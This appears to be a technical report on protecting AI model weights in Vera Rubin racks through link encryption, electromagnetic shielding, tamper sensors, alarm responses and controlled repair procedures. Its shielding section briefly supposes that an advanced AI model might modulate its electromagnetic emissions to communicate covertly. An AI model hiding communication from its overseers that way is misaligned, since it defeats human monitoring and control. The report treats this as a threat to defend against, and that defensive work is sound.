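NVIDIA's list leaves out the connection between a CPU and its memory modules and the one between an accelerator's processor and its HBM, so it does not support VentureBeat's claim that the rack "encrypts every bus".

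The NVLink switches are another likely place for plaintext. They forward data and also combine partial results from different accelerators, which reduces traffic. Petrie and Aarne point out that such a switch has to decrypt the data, compute, and encrypt the result. NVIDIA's description does not explain how the Rubin switches combine results when encryption is on. Until NVIDIA explains this, a planner should assume that the switches handle plaintext and protect the nine switch trays as carefully as the compute trays.

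Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper covers Hopper and Blackwell but not Rubin, and it excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. A Rubin buyer should plan for intruders who tap the CPU's memory, open an accelerator package, disturb the supply voltage or pick up electromagnetic leakage, because encrypting the links prevents none of these attacks.

Cryptography sets the limits of NVIDIA's security domain, so opening the rack does not disturb the domain. This matters for NVIDIA's "confidential bare-metal" option, in which a model's owner runs dedicated machines and keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary, even though the provider's staff may still have the key to the room.

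### Shielded racks

Electronic circuits emit weak electromagnetic signals as they work, and a sensitive receiver nearby may recover information from them. An advanced AI model might also vary these emissions deliberately to communicate in secret. For both reasons, Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks for the machines that process the most sensitive models. Shielding around the room or building protects the outer perimeter, while shielded racks add a second layer or isolate machines from each other within the room.

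The draft takes its figure from a US National Security Agency specification, which requires 100 decibels (dB) of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. A reduction of 100 dB leaves one ten-billionth of a signal's power. At 10 gigahertz the waves are three centimetres long, so narrow gaps around a door can leak. At 1 kilohertz, magnetic fields pass through thin metal, so the shield needs thick or magnetic material such as steel.

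Every opening for cooling, power or data can weaken the shield. Optical fibres can enter through metal tubes that block the waves because they are much narrower than the wavelength, but electrical cables need filters. At full network bandwidth, a Rubin rack needs 144 links of 800 gigabits per second, which means many openings to get right. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether racks need the full 100 dB or a weaker specification would do, and whether the most sensitive machines need a separate rack, room or building.

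Shielding does not detect tampering. A technician with a key could open a shielded rack, fit an interposer and close the door without raising an alarm, and the shield would work as well as before. At most, remeasuring its attenuation might reveal a damaged door seal or a drilled hole, which is weak tamper evidence. The shield also blocks wireless alarms, so sensors inside it have to report by cable or fibre. The draft treats tamper protection as a separate requirement that applies wherever confidential data exists in plaintext. Still, a steel cabinet slows an intruder and gives the sensors a solid mounting surface, so it makes sense to design the shielding and tamper protection together.

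### Choosing a boundary for one rack

Suppose a company serves its own trillion-parameter model from one Vera Rubin rack, in a hall it shares with other tenants. Its main worry is that a hall technician will steal the weights. It needs tamper detection that erases keys and data automatically.

The company can't add a chip-sized enclosure to accelerators it has already bought. The room is a poor main boundary because technicians and other tenants have good reasons to be there, so the choice is between the trays and the rack.

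The rack is a better main boundary for this company than the tray. Sealing the rack takes one enclosure, with two main water pipes, power feeds and a large bundle of fibres passing through it, while sealing the trays takes 27, each built around connectors that have to join automatically as the tray slides in. The rack enclosure also has less surface and leaves the trays unchanged. Because it keeps NVLink inside, a fault in NVIDIA's link encryption would not expose traffic to someone outside.

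The weakness of a rack-level boundary is that opening the rack to replace a failed tray exposes all 72 accelerators. The company then has to either erase everything and stop the service or trust the technician. With a simple sensor on each tray and link encryption on, a technician could instead replace the failed tray under supervision while the others kept running. If the technician opened a second tray, its sensor would trigger the erasure of that tray's keys and memory. Opening the rack outside planned repairs would trigger erasure across the whole rack.

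The chip package also helps by delaying a quick attack, while the rack and room make it hard to carry out a slow one on site. Petrie and Aarne note that an outer enclosure makes it harder to bring tools to the chip. Nobody could set up an ion beam machine in the aisle unnoticed, so an intruder would have to take the accelerator away, and its HBM would lose the weights as soon as it lost power.

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the rack sensors and the tray sensors each miss one intrusion in ten. If the failures are independent, only one intrusion in a hundred will get past both. But if one intruder in 20 is an administrator who switches off both alarm systems, at least one intrusion in 20 will go unnoticed, however good the sensors are. The company would probably gain more from putting different people in charge of the two systems than from adding a third layer.

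The choice changes if regulators want to enforce a limit on how the company uses its own accelerators, because the company controls the room and the alarms, and each rack it opens frees 72 accelerators from the limit. Enclosures around the trays or chips are then worth the longer wait, and a rack enclosure that the company cannot switch off could serve in the meantime.

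## Detecting an intrusion into a server or rack

A machine can erase its keys in time only if it detects someone opening or piercing its enclosure. Designers can choose among four kinds of sensor. A lid switch reacts when somebody opens a cover. A conductive mesh of thin wires in the walls detects the disturbance from a drill or blade. An enclosure can also act as a physical unclonable function (PUF), in which the device measures random manufacturing variations in the mesh and turns them into a cryptographic key. Damage to the mesh destroys the key. Radio sensing fills a metal case with radio waves and compares the echoes with earlier ones.

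| Method | What it measures | What triggers an alarm | With the power off | Around a whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lid switch | Position of a lid or door | The lid moves | Needs a battery, or a switch that stays tripped | Easy, with one switch per door and tray |
| Conductive mesh | Resistance or capacitance of wires in the walls | A cut, a short circuit or a shifted reading | Needs a battery | Hard, because of the area and the openings |
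| PUF enclosure | Small differences in capacitance across a mesh | The device can no longer rebuild its key | Protects stored data without a battery | Hard, for the same reasons |
| Radio sensing | Radio echoes inside a metal case | The echoes differ too much from a stored reference | Needs a battery | Untested; each tray would probably need its own antennas |

Most practical experience with such sensors comes from hardware security modules (HSMs), which are far smaller than an AI rack and produce much less heat.

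### Lid switches

The HSM behind Amazon's Key Management Service has a hard metal case with a removable cover and a switch inside that erases the keys when the cover is opened, according to documentation quoted by Staat and colleagues. The HSM keeps its keys only in volatile memory, so cutting the power also erases them.

HBM gives model weights some of the same protection, but an intruder could still fit an interposer while the power is off. A Rubin tray has no bus-bar power when it is opened, because staff have to slide it out of the rack first, which disconnects it. The switch therefore needs a battery, or a mechanism that stays tripped until an authorised person resets it.

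A switch protects only the panel it is attached to. An intruder who knows its position might cut through the steel elsewhere, or slip in a thin tool to hold the switch down while lifting the lid. A switch is still a sensible first measure against the interposer attacks of 2025, because the attacker has to reach the memory modules, and the lid is the easiest way in.

### What the FIPS levels require

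The usual standard for an HSM's physical protection is FIPS 140, which the US government uses for devices that handle cryptographic keys. The current version, FIPS 140-3, is *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has four levels, and each adds to the one below. The requirements in the table come from a summary by atsec (2019), a testing laboratory. The right-hand column is only a rough translation to AI servers, which the standard was not written for.

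| Level | Physical requirements | Rough equivalent for a server tray |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | The tray as delivered |
| 2 | Tamper evidence and an opaque cover | Seals on the lid, and no view of the circuits through the vents |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating; tamper detection and response for covers and doors; protection from direct probing; environmental failure protection or testing | A sturdy case with a lid switch that erases the keys |
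| 4 | A tamper detection and response envelope; environmental failure protection; mitigation of fault injection | Sensors across every wall of the tray |

The biggest step is from Level 3 to Level 4. A Level 3 device has to react when someone opens its cover, while a Level 4 device also has to react when someone drills through its casing.

Environmental failure protection means the device monitors its voltage and temperature, and shuts down or erases its secrets if either leaves the safe range. At Level 3, the manufacturer can instead have a laboratory verify that extreme conditions don't break the device's security. Fault injection includes the voltage disturbance described earlier.

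### Conductive meshes and IBM's cards

The first mesh enclosures continuously measured electrical resistance, according to *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022). Cutting a wire interrupts the current, and contact between two wires lowers the resistance. Other designs measure capacitance, the ability of neighbouring conductors to store charge. Capacitance can change when a metal tool comes close, so these meshes may detect the tool before it breaks a wire.

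IBM's cryptographic cards are the best-known example. The IBM 4758 was the first product to reach Level 4 of the original FIPS 140-1 standard. Tech Monitor reported IBM's claim that the card erased its secrets if it detected penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or extreme heat or cold. Cold is a danger because chilled memory chips keep their contents longer after losing power, which gives a thief more time to read them.

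A later card, the 4767, plugs into a server's PCIe slot. Staat and colleagues describe a security mesh around it, along with voltage and temperature sensors. IBM (2023) states that the newer 4770 meets Level 4 in all applicable areas.

An attacker can try to defeat a mesh by passing a needle between the wires, or by connecting a bypass before cutting one. Staat and colleagues cite a 2008 attack in which Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson used needles to get around the tamper protection of two payment-card terminals and extract card data and PINs. Staat and colleagues know of no public, successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art hardware security module. But manufacturers keep their designs secret and academics rarely test them, so the lack of published attacks is only moderate evidence that the modules are secure.

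A mesh becomes harder to build as the enclosure grows. A short PCIe card, 17 centimetres by 11, has about 0.04 square metres of surface on its two faces, while a Rubin rack has about ten square metres. With one wire every half millimetre, covering the rack would take 20 kilometres of wire, and the mesh would still have to join up around every pipe and cable. IBM's process already takes many intricate steps and intensive quality control for a single card. Staat and colleagues point out that nobody can open a security mesh and reseal it, which is acceptable for a card that the owner replaces whole but expensive for a tray with four accelerators.

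A card powered from a PCIe slot draws at most 75 watts, so it can lose its heat through a closed case. A single Rubin accelerator produces about 30 times as much heat.

One certificate suggests that Level 4 protection can cover a small server on all sides, not just a card. The US company Private Machines obtained it in 2021 for the ENFORCER R1, a stand-alone enclosure. A year later, however, the Ruhr University Bochum (RUB, 2022) reported that wire-covered foil could protect only individual components such as a processor. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) describes the ENFORCER R1 as suitable for integration into data centres, and HashiCorp's *Private Machines* advertises the related SRX1 as a complete server. Neither source explains what sensors the enclosure uses or whether it could cool an accelerator.

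### Which devices hold Level 4 now

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices on sale, all from IBM and Private Machines. The number is less clear in December 2026 because certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 have expired. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) gives 21 September 2026 as the end date for the IBM 4770. FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to historical status that day, as the HSM maker Utimaco explains in *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*.

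NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows two versions of the 4770 still under review for FIPS 140-3 on 30 November, but does not give the level sought. The ENFORCER R1's certificate ended in May 2026, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2025) lists its successor, the R2, as waiting for review in September 2025. The R2 is not among the 172 modules named on the November list. It may be one of nine others whose names NIST withholds, or it may have passed or left the process.

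None of the Level 4 devices that Petrie and Aarne counted therefore seems to have an active certificate. The hardware is no weaker than before the deadline, but a buyer who needs a current Level 4 certificate should check NIST's database rather than rely on a brochure. New HSMs are often certified only to Level 3. Thales TCT (2026), for example, says its Luna T-Series reached that level under FIPS 140-3 in July 2026.

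Even a current certificate is little guide to how well a device would resist attack by a state. It means a laboratory found that a specific version of the hardware and firmware met the standard's requirements. It does not include an estimate of what defeating the device would cost, or cover every technique that a well-funded attacker might invent. The 4770's certificate marks "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable, so it covers no defences beyond those the standard requires.

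Petrie and Aarne report no public break of the current IBM and Private Machines devices, although someone broke an older IBM coprocessor. They still think states can probably defeat the best enclosures.

The certificate also covers only the card. An owner could store the key for a model's weights in a Level 4 HSM inside an AI server, but the accelerators, which need the decrypted weights, are outside the HSM's mesh.

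### Enclosures that create their own key

An ordinary mesh needs a battery because it can't raise an alarm without power. A PUF enclosure avoids the need for a battery by deriving an encryption key from the mesh itself. The electrodes vary slightly in manufacture, so no two meshes are identical. The device measures the resulting differences in capacitance to calculate the key, which it uses to encrypt its other keys. It doesn't need to store this key, because it can measure the mesh again at every start.

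If someone has drilled through the mesh in the meantime, the measurements change and the calculation gives the wrong key. The device can then no longer decrypt its secrets, even if the intruder has repaired the hole neatly. This would help against someone who intercepts a server on its way to the data centre, when it may be without power for weeks.

Temperature and age also change the measurements, so the device has to correct small errors to get the same key on a warm day as on a cold one. But if it corrects too many, it will also correct the damage from an attack. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* calls this trade-off a dilemma. Suppose the device can correct ten wrong values, a hot day changes six, and a small drill hole changes eight. On a hot day, the hole brings the total to 14 and the key is lost, but on a mild day the device corrects all eight errors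 and the hole goes unnoticed.

A PUF also gives less protection once the machine is running, because the device has already calculated its key and the weights are in memory. Petrie and Aarne estimate that generating the key might take seconds, while some attacks call for a reaction closer to milliseconds. They also warn that an attacker could use tiny probes or a laser to read the key from the device's internal wiring while the key is in use. One defence is to place these wires where nobody can reach them without first destroying the mesh.

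*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that the machine could keep measuring the enclosure after it has calculated the key. The PUF would then protect stored data while the machine is off, and the continuous measurements would detect intruders while it is on. This suits an AI tray, which holds the weights in HBM only when it has power. But the tray would still need a mesh that its coolant and data connections can pass through.

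### Radio sensing inside a metal case

Radio sensing can detect an intrusion without a mesh around the server. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat and colleagues placed two antennas inside a metal case. One antenna sends a signal that bounces off the walls and components many times before it reaches the other. The strength of the received signal at each frequency forms a fingerprint of the interior. A needle, a displaced cable or an extra chip changes some of the paths and alters the fingerprint. The researchers argue that the relationship between the interior and the fingerprint is too complex for an intruder to calculate how to cancel out the change.

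The device stores a reference fingerprint and compares every new measurement with it. For a signal strength *a* now and *b* in the reference, the difference at one frequency is:

*d* = 1 − 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²)

This is 0 if the two values are equal and approaches 1 if they are very different. A signal that becomes 10% stronger gives about 0.005, and one that doubles gives 0.2. The formula compares ratios, so frequencies with a weak signal count as much as those with a strong one. The device then averages *d* over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

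#### The empty box

The first test used an empty aluminium box measuring 60 by 31 by 11 centimetres. The researchers drilled 416 holes in its lid, two centimetres apart, and had a robot lower medical needles through them. A laboratory instrument called a vector network analyser measured the radio signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz.

A needle 0.3 millimetres thick had no noticeable effect until it was about ten millimetres inside the box. Beyond that, the effect grew roughly in proportion to the depth, and it also grew with the needle's thickness. The thinnest needle, at 0.1 millimetres, was reliably detectable once it was 16 millimetres deep.

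A needle is easy to detect in an empty metal box because the signal echoes for a long time and crosses the needle's position many times. Adding a computer mainboard or a mat that absorbs radio waves made the needle's effect smaller. In these tests, the researchers inserted a 0.3-millimetre needle 45 millimetres deep and could still detect it at every hole with the mat in place.

#### The running server

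The second test used a working Dell PowerEdge 2850, a standard 19-inch rack server nine centimetres high. Its spinning fans altered the echoes, and heat made parts expand. Switching on the power supply and then the main fans caused abrupt jumps in the fingerprint. Changes in the processors' workload also moved it up and down, with processor temperatures varying by more than 20°C.

The researchers reduced this problem by taking 300 measurements of the server under random workloads before the test began, then ignoring the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. This step needs no examples of attacks, so a manufacturer would not have to drill holes in every server to calibrate it.

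For ten days, the robot repeatedly inserted a needle one millimetre thick to a depth of 40 millimetres, while the workload alternated between idle and full about every three hours. The researchers set the alarm threshold just high enough that no normal measurement would have triggered it. The laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes, and commercial radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108. Staat and colleagues' word "reliable" fits the laboratory instrument better than the chips, which missed 9 to 27 holes and which a data centre would be more likely to buy.

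The 117 holes also exclude the parts of the server that the antennas covered badly. A needle could fit through 170 holes in the lid, but about 50 of them were over a region where the needle had little effect. More antennas could cover this region. A second blind zone runs along the walls, because radio waves are weak within about a quarter of a wavelength of the metal, roughly 0.8 to 3.7 centimetres at the frequencies used. The server's mainboard was close to the bottom of the case, so someone probing it from below might escape detection.

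#### How far the result goes

Removing the lid changed the fingerprint far more than inserting a needle did, so the method should easily detect a technician who opens a server to fit an interposer. An expert might avoid detection by using a plastic needle that carries a wire thinner than 0.05 millimetres, since plastic barely affects radio waves. Staat and colleagues suggest this attack but did not test it. However, they drilled the holes in advance, and a real intruder might set off the alarm while drilling.

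Speed could also be a problem. The prototype averaged ten measurements at a time, which took 2.5 seconds with the laboratory instrument (0.25 seconds each) and seven seconds with the cheap radios (0.7 seconds each). Both are too slow for an attack that requires a reaction within milliseconds. The researchers had not optimised for speed and expect further engineering to help.

The test also does not show how often false alarms would occur in normal use. It covered one server for ten days, and the researchers chose the threshold to produce no false alarms in that period. At a site with 10,000 trays, even one false alarm per tray per year would mean about 27 a day. A looser threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more needles.

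The researchers also kept the measuring equipment outside the case for convenience. A finished product would need it inside, in an area the radio covers well, with a battery. It would have to treat any loss of power as an intrusion, because somebody could tamper with the sensor while it was off. Jamming the radio would also trigger the alarm, which stops an intruder from disabling the sensor unnoticed but gives a saboteur an easy way to shut the server down.

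Later work has improved the method but has not settled these questions. One version adds a reconfigurable intelligent surface, a panel that electronically changes how it reflects radio waves. The panel makes the sensor less sensitive to fans and harder to fool with manipulated signals, and reduces the bandwidth it needs from several gigahertz to as little as 20 megahertz. Awal, Madanayake and Rahman (2022) moved the sensor closer to the protected parts in *Nearfield RF Sensing for Feature-Detection and Algorithmic Classification of Tamper Attacks*. *Near-Field Microwave Sensing for Chip-Level Tamper Detection* applies the idea to single chips. Staat and colleagues wanted outsiders with full knowledge of a finished design to try to break it, but no such test on a server seems to be public.

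### Enclosures for accelerators are still proposals

Several publications from 2025 and 2026 call for putting accelerators inside tamper-protected enclosures, but none presents one that has been built. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an enclosure around each accelerator, its memory and a second processor that checks how the accelerator is used. Several accelerators could also share an enclosure. If the sensors detected tampering, the enclosure would erase the secrets on both processors, including the key used to sign statements about the accelerator's work.

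Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype from the same line of work, but it measures an accelerator's power consumption to verify what the accelerator is computing, and is not a prototype of the enclosure. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard requires vendors to make accelerators that protect the most sensitive models even when someone physically attacks the hardware, but it does not demonstrate a way to do this.

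Machines that hold model weights are harder to fit with a tamper-detecting enclosure than the hardware security modules (HSMs) that companies can buy. An HSM maker can choose a small, cool circuit board and build the case around it, but an enclosure for accelerators has to fit a design that changes every year or two. Its sensors must also keep working beside several kilowatts of heat.

### From one server to a liquid-cooled rack

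The public evidence covers Level 4 protection for a PCIe card and a small stand-alone enclosure, and radio sensing for one fan-cooled server. No published test seems to cover a mesh, a PUF enclosure or radio sensing around a full liquid-cooled AI rack.

The rack has more than 50 times the volume of the test server, so a needle would probably disturb a smaller share of the radio echoes. Each metal tray also blocks much of the signal from its neighbours, so two antennas in the rack would not be enough to monitor the inside of the trays. Giving each of the 27 compute and switch trays its own pair would take at least 54 antennas.

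The trays are also much flatter than the test server. In a tray 45 millimetres high, a needle inserted to the tested depth of 40 millimetres would almost touch the floor. If the top and bottom 10 millimetres were both blind, only the middle 25 millimetres would be well covered. Higher frequencies could shrink the blind zones, since a quarter of a wavelength is less than 4 millimetres at 20 gigahertz. Staat and colleagues recommend trying such frequencies, partly because suitable radio chips are becoming cheaper.

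Liquid cooling removes much of the disturbance from fans, but it might introduce another, because water absorbs radio waves and its effect on them varies with temperature. Metal pipes would largely shield the water from the radio waves, but plastic hoses would not. Only a test on a running tray can show whether liquid cooling removes more disturbance than it adds.

The company that wants to protect its model in a shared hall can realistically start with switches on the rack doors and on every tray. These would catch a technician who opens a tray normally, provided the switches have a battery and the technician can't reach them from outside. Radio sensing in the trays could help protect against drilling and bypassed switches, but the company should first test it on one tray for several months. The test should include changing workloads and coolant temperatures, holes drilled while the tray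 is running, and both plastic and metal probes.

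## Handling alarms and repairs

When a sensor detects an intruder, staff or the machine must respond, whether by calling a guard, destroying the accelerators, or something in between. Drastic responses leave an intruder less time but make false alarms more damaging. Repairs complicate this further because an authorised technician sets off the same sensors as a thief.

### Five responses, from mildest to most severe

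| Response | Goal it serves | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alert staff | Showing that hardware is unaltered; other goals only if a guard arrives in time | A walk to the rack and an inspection |
| Isolate the rack from the network | Keeping secrets on other machines, and stopping data from leaving over the network | The rack's work stops |
| Move workloads to other machines | Keeping the service running | Some spare capacity for a few hours |
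| Zeroise keys and data | Keeping secrets | Inspecting, testing and reloading the machine |
| Disable the accelerators permanently | Keeping limits on use in place | New accelerators |

An alert can support a claim that hardware is unaltered if it also reaches someone outside the operator's control. Google's *Security best practices* describes this arrangement for servers that Google supplies to customers' own sites. If an unauthorised person opens a server, an intrusion sensor immediately notifies both the customer and Google.

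Isolating a rack from the network helps stop someone who has plugged a laptop into a management port from reaching other machines, but it doesn't stop an interposer, which can record memory traffic without a network. The alarm needs a separate connection that stays up during isolation, or staff will lose contact with the rack when they need to watch it.

Moving workloads to another machine does not by itself protect secrets. The replacement machine should load a clean copy of the model from storage, because an intruder may have altered the suspect machine's memory.

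In an AI rack, zeroisation has to cover more than keys. Erasing the keys makes an encrypted drive unreadable, but the model weights in HBM may be in plaintext, so the machine must overwrite them or cut the power. Overwriting a Rubin accelerator's 288 gigabytes would take at least 13 milliseconds at its full memory speed of about 22 terabytes per second, and only a working accelerator can do it. Cutting the power works even if the accelerator has crashed, though memory chips keep their contents for longer without power if they are chilled.

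Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable a chip permanently. First, large capacitors could charge during normal operation and, after an alarm, discharge a destructive voltage into the chip. This requires no change to the chip, so it suits existing hardware. The second method uses antifuses, which are tiny connections inside a chip that start open and close permanently under a high voltage. A designer could spread thousands or millions of them across the accelerator and make it work only while they are in the right pattern. The third and most experimental method is nanothermite, a reactive material on the chip's surface that a small electrical pulse would ignite.

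HSM makers differ in how severely their devices respond to possible tampering. IBM's installation manual for the 4769 cryptographic card warns that if "tampering or accident" triggers any sensor, the card erases its device key and never works again. Thales' *Tamper Events* describes a graded response, in which mildly abnormal temperature or voltage produces only a warning that clears when conditions return to normal. A larger deviation halts the HSM and deactivates the partitions in use, but decommissions the device only if the owner has chosen that policy. Thales' approach is a better model for an AI rack, where an accidental trigger could destroy 72 accelerators instead of one card.

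### Why power loss looks like an attack

An intruder may cut the power to disable the sensors, and sliding out a Rubin tray disconnects it from the bus bar. A stolen tray and a tray with a failed power supply look the same from a control room because both stop sending their "all OK" signal.

Ordinary power faults are common. The AI company Reflection trained a model on thousands of accelerators, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several power events that made the whole fleet unusable. Individual servers also crashed and became unreachable without warning, mostly because of power faults. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation of the Delta supercomputer in Illinois. One of the eight system-wide outages in that period began when a tornado made the power supply fluctuate.

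With a battery, the sensors can keep measuring through an outage and later report whether anyone opened the enclosure. But if the battery runs out, nobody can tell whether it was opened afterwards, so HSM makers assume that it was. Thales's HSM decommissions itself whenever its battery is removed or runs down, whatever policy the owner has chosen, although it warns when the charge is low. IBM states that its card becomes permanently inoperable if it loses battery power.

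After a power outage, an owner who wants to protect secrets can erase the keys and load new ones only after staff have checked the sensors' records. This adds little disruption because the outage has already wiped the weights from HBM.

It is harder to decide when to disable accelerators permanently. If every loss of mains power triggered this, one blackout would destroy all the accelerators on the site. If only an empty battery triggered it, a long blackout would do the same. If an empty battery did not trigger it, an intruder could unplug the rack and wait for the battery to run out. A larger battery makes accidental loss less likely and the intruder's wait longer, but it does not eliminate either risk.

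### How Google responds to an opened rack

*How Google protects the physical-to-logical space in a data center* describes Google's own practice. The "physical-to-logical space" extends from arm's length of a machine to the software running on it. As of August 2026, the online version was last updated in May 2024. Google warns that its systems may change, so current practice may differ.

Google removes or disables exposed ports and locks the remaining ones in firmware. It encrypts stored data and monitors storage media for tampering. Where the hardware allows, it uses attestation to keep out unauthorised devices. In some situations it also installs secure rack enclosures, which keep passers-by away from the machines and can trigger alarms.

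If a technician without a repair order opens one of these enclosures and lifts a server's cover, the rack door raises an alarm and the server's management controller can report the open chassis. If the server has a hardware root of trust, the controller can also prove that its firmware started safely, which makes the report more credible. Google describes a door alarm combined with an open chassis as a possible high-risk event, although an open door alone could be harmless. Software on the exposed machines can then shut down sensitive services and wipe their data. The network can isolate the rack, and Google can restart the work on other machines or in another data centre.

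Google's account gives no reaction times, false-alarm rates or test results, so it doesn't support the conclusion that an intruder who reaches a machine "can't extract any data". It also doesn't mention accelerators, so it is unclear whether the wiping covers HBM. Google controls the sensors, the software and the network, so the system can protect customers from a rogue employee but not from Google itself.

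### What two false alarms a day would mean

If a company has 2,000 racks and each raises one false alarm every 1,000 days (about three years), its staff will face two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If there were also one real intrusion a year, only one alarm in 731 would be genuine. Staff who have checked hundreds of undisturbed racks may respond more slowly, and an intruder could set off alarms deliberately to encourage this.

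Automatic erasure is practical at this rate of false alarms. Reflection puts every repaired server through an acceptance test of 2 to 2.5 hours before using it again. If inspecting, testing and reloading a rack took four hours, two false alarms a day would take up eight of the 48,000 daily rack-hours, or less than 0.02% of capacity.

A training job spread across all the racks would be disrupted more, because one missing rack can stop the whole job. But such large jobs already stop often. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a projection of one failure every 0.23 hours for a job on 131,072 accelerators, which is about 104 a day. Two false alarms a day would add about 2% to that number.

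If each false alarm permanently disabled a rack, the same false-alarm rate would destroy 144 accelerators a day, and without replacements about 31% of the racks would be gone after a year. To lose only two racks a year, the company would need sensors that raise one false alarm per rack every 1,000 years. A ten-day test on one server, like Staat and colleagues', cannot demonstrate such a rate. Even a year's trial on all 2,000 racks would produce only about two false alarms from which to estimate it. Petrie and Aarne list rare false positives among their design goals but do not specify a rate.

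One remedy is to respond only when two sensors on the same rack go off within ten minutes of each other. If each sensor has one false alarm per 1,000 days, coincidence would trigger a response somewhere among the 2,000 racks about once a century. A coolant leak or a careless repair could still set off both sensors.

Responding only when both sensors detect an intrusion also misses more intrusions. If two independent sensors each miss 10% of intrusions, this rule misses 19%, whereas responding to either sensor would miss only 1%. For better security, Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker cannot disable the system at a single point. If each sensor raised two false alarms a day, a rack with one in each of its 27 trays would have 54 a day.

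The company would still lose less than half a percent of capacity if each of those 54 alarms erased a whole rack and put it out of service for four hours. It could therefore let any single sensor trigger erasure, but require several different kinds of sensor to detect tampering before permanently disabling anything.

### How often a rack needs repair

Repairs are far more frequent than these false alarms. Suppose 5% of accelerators fail each year. A 72-accelerator rack would then have 72 × 0.05 = 3.6 expected faults a year, and if faults are independent, the chance of a year with none is about 3%. The company with 2,000 racks would have about 20 faults a day. If each required opening a rack, authorised openings would outnumber false alarms by ten to one.

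Spare accelerators can postpone the need to open a rack. If a rack has eight spares, there is about a 1% chance that more than eight accelerators will fail within a year. But relying on spares assumes that one failed accelerator leaves its neighbours usable. Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026) write in *HardwareDx*, a paper on Google's repair system, that the whole machine stops working when a component fails.

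In a Rubin rack, eight spares make up two trays of four. If every fault disables its whole tray, the chance of losing more than two trays within a year is about 68%. Two spare trays are still useful because they increase the average time from about three months to ten before the rack has to be opened.

Measured fault rates can be higher than 5%. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 Blackwell accelerators over 55 days, during which error codes identified ten accelerator faults. That is 13% per accelerator per year, or 9.5 faults a year in a rack of 72. At that rate, even eight spares that staff could use individually would have about a 61% chance of running out within a year. But ten faults are a small sample, consistent with an annual rate from about 6% to 24%.

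Many of these faults don't require anyone to open the rack. For the error codes that Lablup recorded, NVIDIA recommended resetting the accelerator in six cases, rebooting the server in two and restarting the software in two. Staff can do all of this remotely, although a fault that keeps returning will eventually need a repair.

Kim and colleagues cite two studies of how often restarting a training job on the same hardware resolves a failure. Restarting resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 accelerators. At Lablup's rate, that would leave between 2.6 and 7.3 faults per rack per year that need at least a reset. Some of those would not need a technician, so 3.6 accelerator repairs a year is a reasonable planning figure.

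Faults may also be concentrated in a few machines. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, though some of these exclusions were precautions. Retiring a fault-prone tray early could therefore prevent several later faults.

#### Other parts that fail

Wen and colleagues report that Google's machines each have more than 100 replaceable units. In Reflection's fleet, failed switches caused most of the NVLink faults, and a Rubin rack has nine switch trays. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between network cards and switches fail each month. At that rate, a Rubin rack, with 144 network links, would have about one link failure a year.

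Drives, CPU memory, power shelves and coolant fittings can fail too. NVIDIA includes leak detection in its earlier 72-accelerator rack to prevent equipment damage. For hardware in general, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of monthly failure rates between 2% and 5%, with many failures needing vendor repair. If these percentages refer to servers, a rack with 18 compute trays would have four to eleven failures a year.

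An owner can open the enclosure less often by keeping parts that never handle plaintext outside it. Power shelves are an obvious candidate, but moving them outside would make it easier for an intruder to disturb the trays' supply voltage.

Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems need 5–20% extra capacity to cover accelerator failures. Two spare trays out of 18 come to 11%, but this margin is less adequate in a sealed rack than the comparison suggests. An ordinary data centre soon returns repaired servers to service, while a sealed rack has to do without a failed tray until somebody opens it.

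Repairing one fault can also require opening a rack several times. For a suspected CPU fault, Google's technicians first remove and reconnect the part. If the machine still fails its tests, they swap the CPU, and after that the motherboard. Each round of tests takes many hours. With a sealed rack, it would be better to swap the whole tray once and look for the fault on a workbench.

More accurate diagnosis also helps. HardwareDx uses test results and a map of the machine's parts to predict which part is faulty. In a live comparison with Google's hand-written rules, it reduced the average repair time on H100 machines by 18%.

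### Opening a rack and closing it again

Repairs give a dishonest technician a good excuse to stand beside an open tray with tools in hand. The following procedure makes that excuse harder to exploit, although every step can fail.

1. Someone other than the technician approves the repair for a particular rack, tray and time. DatacenterDynamics describes electronic locks that managers can administer remotely, so that each person can open only the racks they are authorised to work on. This step fails if the technician caused the fault. Someone who damages a connector on Monday may receive a genuine repair order on Tuesday.

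2. The operator moves the work elsewhere, erases all secrets within the technician's reach and blocks the delivery of new keys. A broken machine may be unable to carry out or confirm the erasure. The operator should then cut its power to clear the HBM and assume that the drives still hold secrets. A Google white paper describes a suitable rule for retired drives. Authorised staff check that each drive is blank, and any drive they cannot erase stays in secure storage until a crusher and a shredder destroy it.

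3. Two people attend, and the rack opens only when both have identified themselves. Data Center Knowledge lists fingerprint locks among the options. The rule fails if the two are working together, or if the observer wouldn't recognise an interposer. Choosing an observer from another company makes collusion less likely, but that person may also know less about the hardware.

4. Cameras record the work, and the pair logs the serial number of every part that enters or leaves. A technician's back can block the camera, and a recording is of little use if nobody watches it. Anyone who can delete recordings should not also be able to open racks.

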